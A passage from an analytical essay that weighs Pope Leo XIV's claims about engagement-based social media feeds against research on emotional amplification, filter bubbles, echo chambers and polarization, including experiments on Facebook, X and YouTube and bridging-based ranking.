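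His first statement deserves more trust than his second. It is an admission against the company's interest by someone who ran the product, and it is better evidence for the reply mechanism than anything outside researchers have been able to collect. The second is a favorable report on the company's own fix, and the quoted post doesn't say how X defined or counted ragebait. Still, such a fix makes sense. In the invented example, multiplying the reply term for friends by 15 would give a friend's quiet post, with a 1% chance of a reply, 1.5 points from replies alone, enough to outrank a stranger's indignant post.

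### The companies' case for counting engagement

Companies have reasons beyond advertising revenue for relying on engagement. The workshop paper is a fair source for them because Cunningham and colleagues want platforms to use more non-engagement signals and had no motive to overstate the value of the signals already in use.

Their strongest evidence is that people use chronological feeds less. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Several platforms reported that these users were also less likely to keep coming back, and that the difference lasted months or years.

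In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, how often a user returns is better evidence of a feed's value to them than how long they stay, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A user who returns every day is at least breaking even, but may gain nothing, like the user in the example above who viewed 20 items.

Chronological feeds can also contain worse material. In the 2020 experiment, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter's chronological group saw about 8% more posts that the company classed as marginally abusive. These comparisons make ranking by engagement look somewhat better than it would alone, because the companies had also included measures of quality in the rankings they tested.

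Contributors to Lawfare with long experience of large platforms argue that companies don't optimize for engagement alone, and that companies that want to last have to look after the health of their platforms. Some experiments support this. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken a comparison group's. Facebook did roughly the opposite by removing many of the quality measures from some users' rankings. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

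These results also help explain how a company can end up rewarding quick reactions anyway. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A team that tested Facebook's change for two weeks would probably have seen activity rise and called it a success, even if nobody on the team wanted angrier users.

Company leaders have acknowledged the problem. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterward that they didn't like it. Pinterest has said that ranking purely by engagement can promote low-quality "or even harmful" content, as Social Media Today reported. Both companies gave this as a reason to add other signals, and neither proposed to stop counting engagement.

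### Is there a penalty on reflection?

Pope Leo XIV wrote of "abundant evidence" for his first claim, that feeds reward quick emotion and penalize reflection. That description is fair for the part about emotion, at least on Twitter and X in the United States, where separate teams have found that the feed amplifies emotion and a former head of product has confirmed part of the mechanism. The part about reflection is mostly an inference from how ranking works.

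X's published formula doesn't lower a post's score for making people think. Any penalty is indirect, because a post that makes readers type will rank above one that leaves them thinking quietly. Some of what platforms count favors slower responses. X predicts whether a user will linger, and Twitter's 2023 formula had a term for staying on a post for at least two minutes. YouTube began counting watch time as well as clicks in 2012. Experts at the workshop thought that a long comment predicted whether a user would return better than a short one did. Leo's contrast between quick emotions and "time-consuming" responses is therefore too simple as a description of the signals, although a person can easily spend two minutes on a post because it contains an entertaining argument.

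In the most relevant evidence, many of the workshop's participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, particularly posts about politics and health. A 2019 internal Facebook analysis found the same pattern using the company's own quality scores. A 2023 experiment on X, which Nature Asia (2026) summarizes, found that the algorithm demoted traditional news outlets and showed more posts by political activists. This may be the closest evidence to a direct observation of the penalty on reflective content, though many news stories require no reflection and some activists write long, careful arguments.

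Researchers have also compared engagement rankings with what people say they value. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from those they thought an ideal feed should put first. In an experiment reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set up feeds according to their chosen values, and the order of the posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feeds. One would expect no correlation if the engagement algorithm ignored those values, and a negative correlation if it penalized them.

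Epstein and colleagues found a negative correlation with values such as caring, but caring is not the same as reflection. Milli and colleagues asked participants about anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, but not whether a post had made them think. Adding that question to the next audit would directly test the second half of Leo's claim.

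## Do feeds shut people into bubbles?

Leo's second claim is that engagement algorithms isolate people in bubbles of "easy consensus and easy outrage", though a ranking can favor indignation without isolating anyone. People debating this claim tend to conflate three ideas with different causes, and often cite evidence for one to support another.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and choice

An algorithm creates a filter bubble, whereas an echo chamber can form for any reason. A village where everyone votes the same way can be an echo chamber even without any media. Selective exposure is a person's own habit of choosing material they agree with. Someone who subscribes only to one party's newspaper is doing this without an algorithm.

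The idea of the echo chamber is older than that of the filter bubble. According to *Where do cross-cutting discussions happen?*, a study of comments on political YouTube videos, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the echo chamber metaphor to online life in his book *Republic.com* (2001). He worried mostly about readers who filter for themselves. Later writers used the metaphor for Rush Limbaugh's radio show and Fox News, which have no feed. The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), after noticing that two people could type the same words into Google and get different results. He was mostly concerned about companies that filter what people see without asking them.

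Leo's sentence combines ideas from the two books. Like Pariser, he blames an algorithm, in his case for creating the like-minded groups Sunstein describes. To support his claim, researchers would have to show that people online are mostly among others who agree with them and that the ranking put them there.

### How to measure a bubble

*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of definitions, gives a strict mathematical definition of an echo chamber. A user is in one if they can see at least γ accounts and all of those accounts hold beliefs within a small distance, ε, of their own. A single account outside that distance is enough to disqualify a user. Few people on a large platform would qualify, so researchers usually measure degrees of isolation.

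One measure of a bubble is the share of a person's feed that comes from like-minded sources. Another is audience segregation, or how far conservatives and liberals see different things. Suppose the average story that conservatives see has an audience that is 70% conservative, and the average story that liberals see has one that is 30% conservative. A common index of segregation is the difference between those two percentages, here 40 points. It would be 0 if both sides saw the same stories and 100 if they had none in common.

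### What Facebook users see

Facebook (2015) made an early attempt to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices, studying users who listed themselves as liberal or conservative. Of the hard news their friends shared, 29.5% cut across ideological lines, compared with 28.9% of the news that appeared in their feeds and 24.9% of the news they clicked on. The share therefore fell by 0.6 percentage points through ranking and by another 4 through users' clicks. Facebook had an obvious interest in this result. The two effects also overlap, because people click more on whatever the ranking puts near the top.

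Five years later, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked on the study with outside academics, who controlled the analysis and took no payment. A classifier scored each user's politics from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Friends scoring 0.4 or less counted as liberal, and those scoring 0.6 or more as conservative. A Page's score was the average for the people who followed or shared it.

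In the summer of 2020, the median Facebook user got 50.4% of their feed from politically like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, while 23.1% got less than a quarter from them. The pattern was almost the same among people who used Facebook every day. Politics made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed. Someone whose like-minded sources are mostly relatives posting about everyday life is in a bubble only in a technical sense, although Nyhan and colleagues point out that even these posts can reinforce a political identity.

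These figures don't show whether the algorithm or the users did the sorting. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) came closer to an answer in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*. For 208 million American users, they compared the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds, the news that did appear, and the news people engaged with. Liberals and conservatives were already highly segregated in the news that could have appeared. The algorithm separated them further, and so did users' choices about what to engage with. The separation was also lopsided, with a substantial part of the news reaching only conservatives.

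Nyhan and colleagues then tested the effect of showing people less from like-minded sources. For three months around the 2020 election, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from such sources for about half of 23,377 volunteers. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because more of the replacements came from sources in the middle. Users also partly offset the change by engaging with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

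None of the eight main attitude measures, including affective polarization, changed detectably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, which would be 0.6 of a degree on a feeling thermometer with an SD of 20 degrees. This result counts more against Leo's claim that bubbles lead to polarization than against the existence of bubbles. But three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of earlier use, and removing like-minded posts may not have the opposite effect of adding them.

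### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, instead made recommendations more slanted. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that imitated YouTube and used its videos. In the first three, participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage, then picked each following video from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four matched the slant of the video they had just watched, depending on the participant's group.

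The slanted list made liberals' viewing 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' 12 points more conservative, when picking at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points. It had little effect on their opinions. In one experiment, two groups moved toward the slant by 0.03 and 0.05 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, but almost every other effect on attitudes was indistinguishable from zero. The starting video did shift moderates' opinions, so the videos could persuade at least some people.

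Liu and colleagues also looked for "rabbit holes", sequences of recommendations that grow more extreme as the viewer goes on. YouTube's real recommendations did not grow more extreme, and after an extreme video they were slightly more moderate. For the fourth experiment, the researchers built increasingly extreme sequences and assigned people to watch them, and again found no substantial polarizing effect.

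The first three experiments are a limited test of Leo's claim. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The slanted lists shifted people's choices but always included a video from the other side, so no one was cut off from opposing views. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small, vulnerable group.

### A ranking that learns from its keenest readers

Liu and colleagues fixed their recommendations in advance, whereas a real feed learns from what earlier users did. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studied that feedback with a mathematical model and two experiments.

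In the first experiment, 432 Americans saw ten articles about the same event, each labeled left, center or right and listed in random order. They clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it. People tended to choose articles from their own side, and they clicked on each position in the list about 9% more often than the one below it. Nearly half of those with the strongest views said they would like or share what they read, compared with 30 to 40% of everyone else.

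In the second experiment, 1,534 people arrived one after another, and each person's response changed the list for those who came later. Every click added points to an article:

points in the list for the reader's own political group = 1, or 1 + *η* if the reader would like or share it

points in the lists for other groups = (1 − *λ*) × the same amount

Here *η* is the bonus for engagement and *λ* is the degree of personalization. In the neutral ranking both were 0, so every click added one point in every reader's list. In the engagement ranking *η* was 100 and *λ* was 1. An article that a left-leaning reader wanted to share gained 101 points in the list for left-leaning readers and none in the other lists, so one share counted for more than a hundred readings without a share. The table gives the average position of each kind of article, with 1 at the top and 10 at the bottom.

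| Source of article | Neutral ranking, all readers | Engagement ranking, left-leaning readers | Engagement ranking, center readers | Engagement ranking, right-leaning readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Center | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

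Under the neutral ranking, centrist articles rose to the top for everyone. Under the engagement ranking, each side's own articles rose instead, and both sides clicked about 20% more on the most extreme ones, mostly in place of centrist ones. People with strong views had liked and shared more, so moderates on the same side saw those people's favorites first and could click on them without having been persuaded of anything.

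This is the best experimental support for Leo's image of an algorithm that closes groups in, but the setup was deliberately exaggerated. The ranking sorted readers by the politics they had declared and ignored the other groups. "Extreme" is also a strong word for articles from outlets that a news-comparison site labels simply "Left" or "Right". D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks, so they can't say whether anyone's opinions or feelings changed. They tested personalization and the engagement bonus separately only in simulations, where personalization did more to separate the two sides.

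The design of the recommendations also mattered in a simulation in *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026). Simulated people entered echo chambers faster when the system recommended content similar to what they already consumed than when it based recommendations on links between people. X's feed uses both methods to some extent.

### Outrage usually needs an opponent

It would be odd for one bubble to produce both "easy consensus" and "easy outrage", because people can agree without hearing from the other side, but outrage requires hearing something from or about it. Twitter's engagement ranking seems to have shown users plenty of such material. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the number from the other side, so it would have put users in a tighter bubble than the engagement algorithm did.

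Contact with opponents doesn't necessarily make people more tolerant. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then paid some of them to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became substantially more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

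*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts that finding with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which seeing news from opposing outlets reduced affective polarization. Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, whereas the Facebook experiment measured feelings about people, so both results could be right. People may also find it easier to read news from an opposing outlet than a daily stream of posts from opposing politicians.

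Contrary to the bubble thesis, the sociologist Petter Törnberg (2022) argues in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* that digital media polarize people by bringing them out of their local bubbles. He attributes this to "sorting", in which separate disagreements line up along party lines. Two neighbors who vote differently may still support the same football team or attend the same church, and those ties limit how much they can dislike each other. If people's teams and churches also divide by party, the neighbors lose the ties that offset their political disagreement.

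In Törnberg's computer model, simulated people become more like those they interact with. If they interact locally, each region develops its own mixture of identities. In the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), Törnberg says a Mississippi Republican may then have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. Once people interact across the whole country, Republicans in both states become more alike, and the differences within each party shrink. The country splits into two hostile camps, even though each interaction made two people more alike. Törnberg compares the internet to the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where boys who can all see one another still form warring tribes.

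If he is right, a chronological feed would do much of the same damage, because it can also connect people with distant strangers. His account is closer to what Pope Francis wrote in 2019, about people who define themselves by what divides them, than to Leo's message. But a model like this can only show that a process is possible, not how much of the hostility in any real country came about that way.

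### Division without an engagement algorithm

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal simulated platform to see how much division would appear. Its 500 users were LLM agents with profiles based on respondents to an American election survey. They could post about the news, repost and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, the network had split along party lines. Its average score was −0.84 on an index that runs from −1, when all links stay within a group, to 1, when all links are between groups. About 92 of every 100 links joined members of the same party.

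Half of each agent's basic feed consisted of popular posts by strangers, so the feed already favored engagement, and Larooij and Törnberg's description of the result as division without a recommendation algorithm isn't quite accurate. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a cleaner test. Attention then spread more evenly among users, but the agents were no less likely to stick to their own party, and partisan users gained slightly more influence. Showing agents more posts from the other side also made little difference. The most effective change, favoring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning, only moved the index to −0.74.

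An LLM asked to play a Republican may act out a stereotype of one, so these numbers may not reflect how real people behave. Hiding the agents' biographies from one another changed little, which partly addresses this concern. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, used 13,835 agents to test ways of getting people to engage with more verified news. The results pointed in the same direction as a comparable experiment on humans. This offers some further reassurance, but the comparison was about news, not whom people choose to follow.

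Real users do some of this sorting themselves. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports experiments in which bots with visible political leanings followed real people, who were more likely to block bots from the other side. This fits the simulation, but both seem to conflict with Törnberg's remark in 2022 that "we just aren't finding any echo chambers". His simulated platform produced very strong ones, at least in who followed whom. He may think that real people see plenty of posts from outside those networks, as the Facebook figures suggest.

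### The best reply on behalf of bubbles

Bubbles could still matter even if they affect only a minority of users, because that minority is large. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, and about a fifth of them, nearly 48 million people, got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Some fringe forums are much more complete echo chambers. Törnberg and Törnberg (2024) studied 20 years of discussion on one of them in *Inside a White Power echo chamber*. An average across all users could hide serious effects on groups like these, although Nyhan and colleagues looked for larger effects among people with more like-minded feeds and found none.

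A bubble can also help misinformation spread, even if it doesn't change how anyone feels about the other party. According to *Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation*, false stories spread further in politically segregated networks, where an implausible claim can pass between sympathetic readers without reaching a skeptic. Consistent with this, when the Facebook experiment made like-minded sources less prominent, the share of posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%.

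The most persuasive reply is that isolation and outrage can go together. Nyhan and colleagues classified posts by who shared them and did not measure the posts' slant. If a Democrat reposts the worst thing a Republican said that day, it counts as like-minded content for other Democrats. They can all agree about it, and they see the other side only through examples their own side picked. This would be a bubble of easy consensus and easy outrage, much as Leo describes. The usual measures would miss it, and the objection that outrage requires contact would not apply.

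People can form this kind of bubble without a feed, though. Limbaugh spent three decades on the radio telling a mostly conservative audience what liberals had said. The problem isn't concentrated among the young, either. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* reports that Americans aged 55 and over were five times as likely as those under 25 to have a segregated, right-leaning diet of online news, even though they were much less likely to get their news online.

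## Do engagement algorithms increase polarization?

Pope Leo XIV writes that engagement algorithms "increase social polarization", but he doesn't say what he is comparing them with. Researchers have compared them with chronological feeds, with rankings that favor less hostile posts, and with leaving social media. Their results range from no detectable effect to a small one, partly because they used different comparisons.

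### Switching to a chronological feed

The most direct test of Leo's claim is to turn an engagement algorithm off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this in the Facebook and Instagram experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, during the US election, a randomly chosen group of volunteers saw chronological feeds while the rest kept the standard ranking. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization in both people's opinions and their feelings about the other party.

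*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of what the Facebook group saw, and that uncivil posts fell by almost half. Posts from opposing sources also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, while political posts became more common. Yet over the three months the two groups did not differ detectably in affective polarization, polarization over issues or political knowledge. The changes may have offset one another, since people saw fewer uncivil posts but more political ones.

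Critics later found a problem with the comparison group. After the vote on 3 November, Meta made emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report the 63 changes made during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used Meta's data on news links to estimate the effect of these changes, and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so a good part of that difference may have come from the emergency changes.

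About 50 of the study's 90 days came after the vote, so for much of the experiment Guess and colleagues may have been comparing a chronological feed with a ranking that Meta was deliberately cleaning up. Editors at *Science*, which had published the study, wrote that this may have affected its conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The criticism most weakens the idea that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on polarization less, because nobody has shown that the everyday ranking would have produced a different result. But the study can't rule out that the everyday ranking increases polarization. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources by Nyhan and colleagues ran on the same dates, so it has the same weakness.

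Meta also helped choose the research questions and methods. Iyer notes that Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda".

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did not need X's help to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, because X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep using it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Because 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 24% the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

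Switching the algorithm on moved people's political views in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all these questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

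Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see after leaving the algorithmic feed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. A researcher who only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss what it has already done, which may partly explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect.

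It doesn't support Leo's claim about hostility, though. An index of partisanship and affective polarization changed by −0.004 SD when people switched the algorithm on and by 0.002 SD when they switched it off. If the algorithm made people dislike the other party, the effect should have appeared among those who had just started using it. However, the algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed in 2023 had chosen that feed. Many had probably used the algorithm before, and they may be the people it affects least.

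The shift in opinions might still be another kind of polarization. It seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. If so, the two sides ended up further apart on the issues without liking each other any less. The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, and the direction of the shift may be specific to X in America in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the same pursuit of engagement could favor other political views in other countries.

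### Moving hostile posts up and down

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of political hostility in users' feeds, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and altered their feeds with a browser extension, leaving them unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day experiment. An LLM checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

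For some participants, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which produced the 2.11-degree rise in warmth toward the other party described earlier. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their political attitudes, and their feelings toward the other party cooled by 2.48 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but together they are more convincing because feelings moved in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted. The added posts resemble Leo's bubble of "easy consensus and easy outrage".

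The two effects were about the same size, although the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by only 23% in the other. Adding a few hostile posts may have as large an effect as removing many, or the estimates may be too rough to compare. While scrolling, participants also felt about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. Piccardi and colleagues found no such difference in emotions in the survey afterward.

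This is good evidence that hostile posts polarize people, at least for a week, but it doesn't show that engagement-based ranking is responsible for those posts. In the same data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues did find more hostility toward the other side in the engagement feed than in the chronological one. Together the two studies make Leo's claim plausible, because ranking adds some hostility and hostility makes people colder toward the other side. But when Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole process by switching X's algorithm on, they detected no change in how people felt about the parties.

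### Bridging-based ranking

Engagement-based ranking scores posts by their predicted reactions, even if those reactions all come from one side. Bridging-based ranking instead favors posts that people on opposing sides are likely to value. One simple method is to estimate how each side would rate a post, then rank posts by the lower of the two ratings.

Suppose Democrats would give a post 5 out of 5 and Republicans would give it 2, while both parties would give another post 3. Ranking by average approval puts the first post on top, 3.5 to 3. A bridging-based ranking gives the first post a score of 2, its lower rating, and puts the other post on top, so a partisan post can't make up for the other side's dislike by pleasing its own side more. X uses a similar principle in Community Notes, its system for choosing which user-written corrections to display.

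*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of ranking and several alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. A browser extension changed the feeds of American users from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, randomly assigned to one of five new rankings or to a control group. The researchers chose two of the rankings themselves and the other three through a competition. The last two columns of the table give the change in daily use on participants' computers.

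| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Time on X | Time on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | +9 seconds | −18 seconds |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042 | +29 seconds | −22 seconds |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats or Republicans | −0.020 | +21 seconds | −27 seconds |
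| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an LLM expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −30 seconds | +4 seconds |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 | +11 seconds | −23 seconds |

Polarization fell by an average of 0.027 SD across the five rankings. All five estimates were reductions, but only those for Add News and for the ranking that moved toxic posts down are clearly distinguishable from zero. Diverse Approval, which comes closest to the two-rating method above, had the smallest estimated effect. This isn't strong evidence against the method, because the estimates are too imprecise to show which ranking was best, and the researchers had not systematically checked how well the LLM judged what the two parties would value.

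Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance in two of the rankings, but they dropped that measure when they found that it mostly measured comment length. A company that tried to build a feed to reward the "effort required to understand and reflect" could easily end up rewarding long posts.

The new rankings had mixed effects on time spent. On average, participants spent 19 more seconds a day on X, 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit. They used X on their computers for only about three minutes a day, so 19 seconds is an increase of roughly a tenth. X's own ranking therefore did not maximize the time these users spent there, and a less polarizing feed need not reduce a platform's business.

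Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD on an index of good and bad experiences. Most of this effect came from the Challenging Stereotypes and Add News rankings. News can be unpleasant, and both rankings also showed people posts from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. People may enjoy a feed less even if it improves how they feel about their opponents.

### How much is 1.5 degrees?

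The polarization index in this experiment combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by an average of about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, so Stray and colleagues equate the change to two and a half years' worth:

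1.5 degrees ÷ 0.6 degrees a year = 2.5 years

The calculation is correct, but it makes the effect sound bigger than it is. The average gap among participants was about 40 degrees, so the new rankings closed less than 4% of it. Forty years at 0.6 degrees a year comes to 24 degrees, and 1.5 degrees is a sixteenth of that. The benefit also came once, and nothing in the experiment suggests that keeping the new ranking would add another 1.5 degrees every few months.

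The 1.5-degree estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a reduction of about 3 degrees to no reduction. The evidence for an effect on the combined index is stronger, but that index can't be converted into years.

Part of the change came from people feeling less warmth toward their own party. Warmth toward the other party rose by 0.025 SD and warmth toward their own fell by 0.028 SD, though neither change is distinguishable from zero by itself. Both count as depolarization when it is measured as the gap between the two, but only the increased warmth toward the other party resembles what Leo seems to want, which is for people to listen to those they disagree with.

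This also makes the result harder to compare with the earlier X experiment. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees includes only feelings toward the other party. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from those feelings, the comparable figure is perhaps 0.7 or 0.8 degrees, around a third of the earlier result.

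Other attempts to reduce partisan hostility have had larger effects, but they may be harder to sustain. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found that they changed thermometer ratings by 5.4 degrees on average. Most were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that anyone could repeat the sessions on a large scale. A platform, by contrast, could change its ranking for all its users at once and leave the change in place.

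### Why the results differ

The experiments' results are more compatible than their headlines make them seem. The two that found an effect changed what appeared in the feed, while the two that found none switched users between feeds the platforms already offered. A chronological feed isn't designed to reduce hostility. So the evidence that a better ranking can reduce polarization is stronger than the evidence that engagement-based ranking is worse than having no algorithm.

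The null result on X from Gauthier and colleagues rules out a large increase in polarization but not a small one. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.035 SD either way, so the study could have missed an increase of about 0.03 SD, roughly the size of the effect in the five-ranking experiment. The comparison is approximate because the two teams built their indexes differently.

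The participants differed too. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, so those feeds had more hostile material to reduce than a typical user's. In the five-ranking experiment, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. All four experiments took place in the United States, three of them around a presidential election, when people's feelings about the parties may be especially hard to change.

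None of these experiments lasted long compared with the years many people have spent on social media. The five-ranking experiment ran for about six months, but most participants had used a new ranking for only three or four months when they took the final survey in January 2025. Only 3,739 people completed that survey. People in the new rankings were no more likely to drop out than those in the control group, so the dropouts probably did not bias the result, though they made it less precise.

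Experiments on individuals can also miss a large part of what an algorithm does. If a ranking rewards anger, politicians and journalists have a reason to write angrier posts. Those posts then reach everyone, including the control group and people who see them only when television news repeats them. An experiment measures the difference between two groups of users, so it can't detect an effect that is the same in both. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, users who were given a chronological feed had friends who still used the algorithmic feed and shared what they found there.

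For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect a new ranking to reduce polarization more if a platform gives it to everyone. They also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so participants still saw the ordinary ranking there. These are good reasons to think the true effect is larger than the measured one, and they are the best defense of Leo's claim. But nobody has measured how much larger. People who post for a living could also learn to sound constructive without becoming fairer to their opponents.

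Simulations can give some idea of what happens when everyone switches to a chronological feed at once. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the simulated switch reduced activity by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but raised it in about a third of the months. The simulation covered engagement, not polarization, but it suggests that the effect of changing a whole platform could depend on when the change happens.

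### Polarization without the feed

American polarization was rising before engagement-based ranking existed, so feeds can't have started the rise, though they could have prolonged it or sped it up. The average rise of 0.6 degrees a year covers four decades, and Twitter introduced its feed algorithm only in 2016. If the rise was steady, about half of it came before Facebook existed.

Comparisons between countries also suggest that algorithms alone don't explain polarization. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared wealthy democracies over several decades and found that affective polarization had risen fastest in the United States. It had fallen in several other countries, including Germany and Sweden, although people there use the same platforms. If algorithms polarized people everywhere, the trends should have been more consistent. National politics must make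 a large difference, perhaps by determining how much hostile material algorithms have to promote. America's two-party system and the sorting of religion, race and region along party lines are plausible causes unrelated to ranking.

In deactivation studies, researchers pay people to leave a platform for a few weeks, which tests the combined effect of everything on the platform. Gauthier and colleagues note that political polarization fell when Americans left Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections. The change was mainly in views on policy, and the effect on feelings toward the other party was not statistically significant. A much larger study before the 2020 election included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Its estimated effects on both kinds of polarization were close to zero.

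In Bosnia and Herzegovina, leaving Facebook had the opposite effect. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found that people who deactivated their accounts came to regard other ethnic groups less favorably than those who stayed did. This was mostly true of people who met few members of those groups offline. For them, Facebook may have been one of the few places to encounter people from other groups.

Deactivation can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' news, groups and arguments with relatives. But if social media were a main cause of hostility between the parties, taking all of it away for six weeks should probably have made some visible difference.

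### Listening and thinking critically

Leo also claims that engagement algorithms "reduce our ability to listen and think critically". No experiment on feeds has tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from two of the outcomes that Stray and colleagues measured, news knowledge and empathy with the other party.

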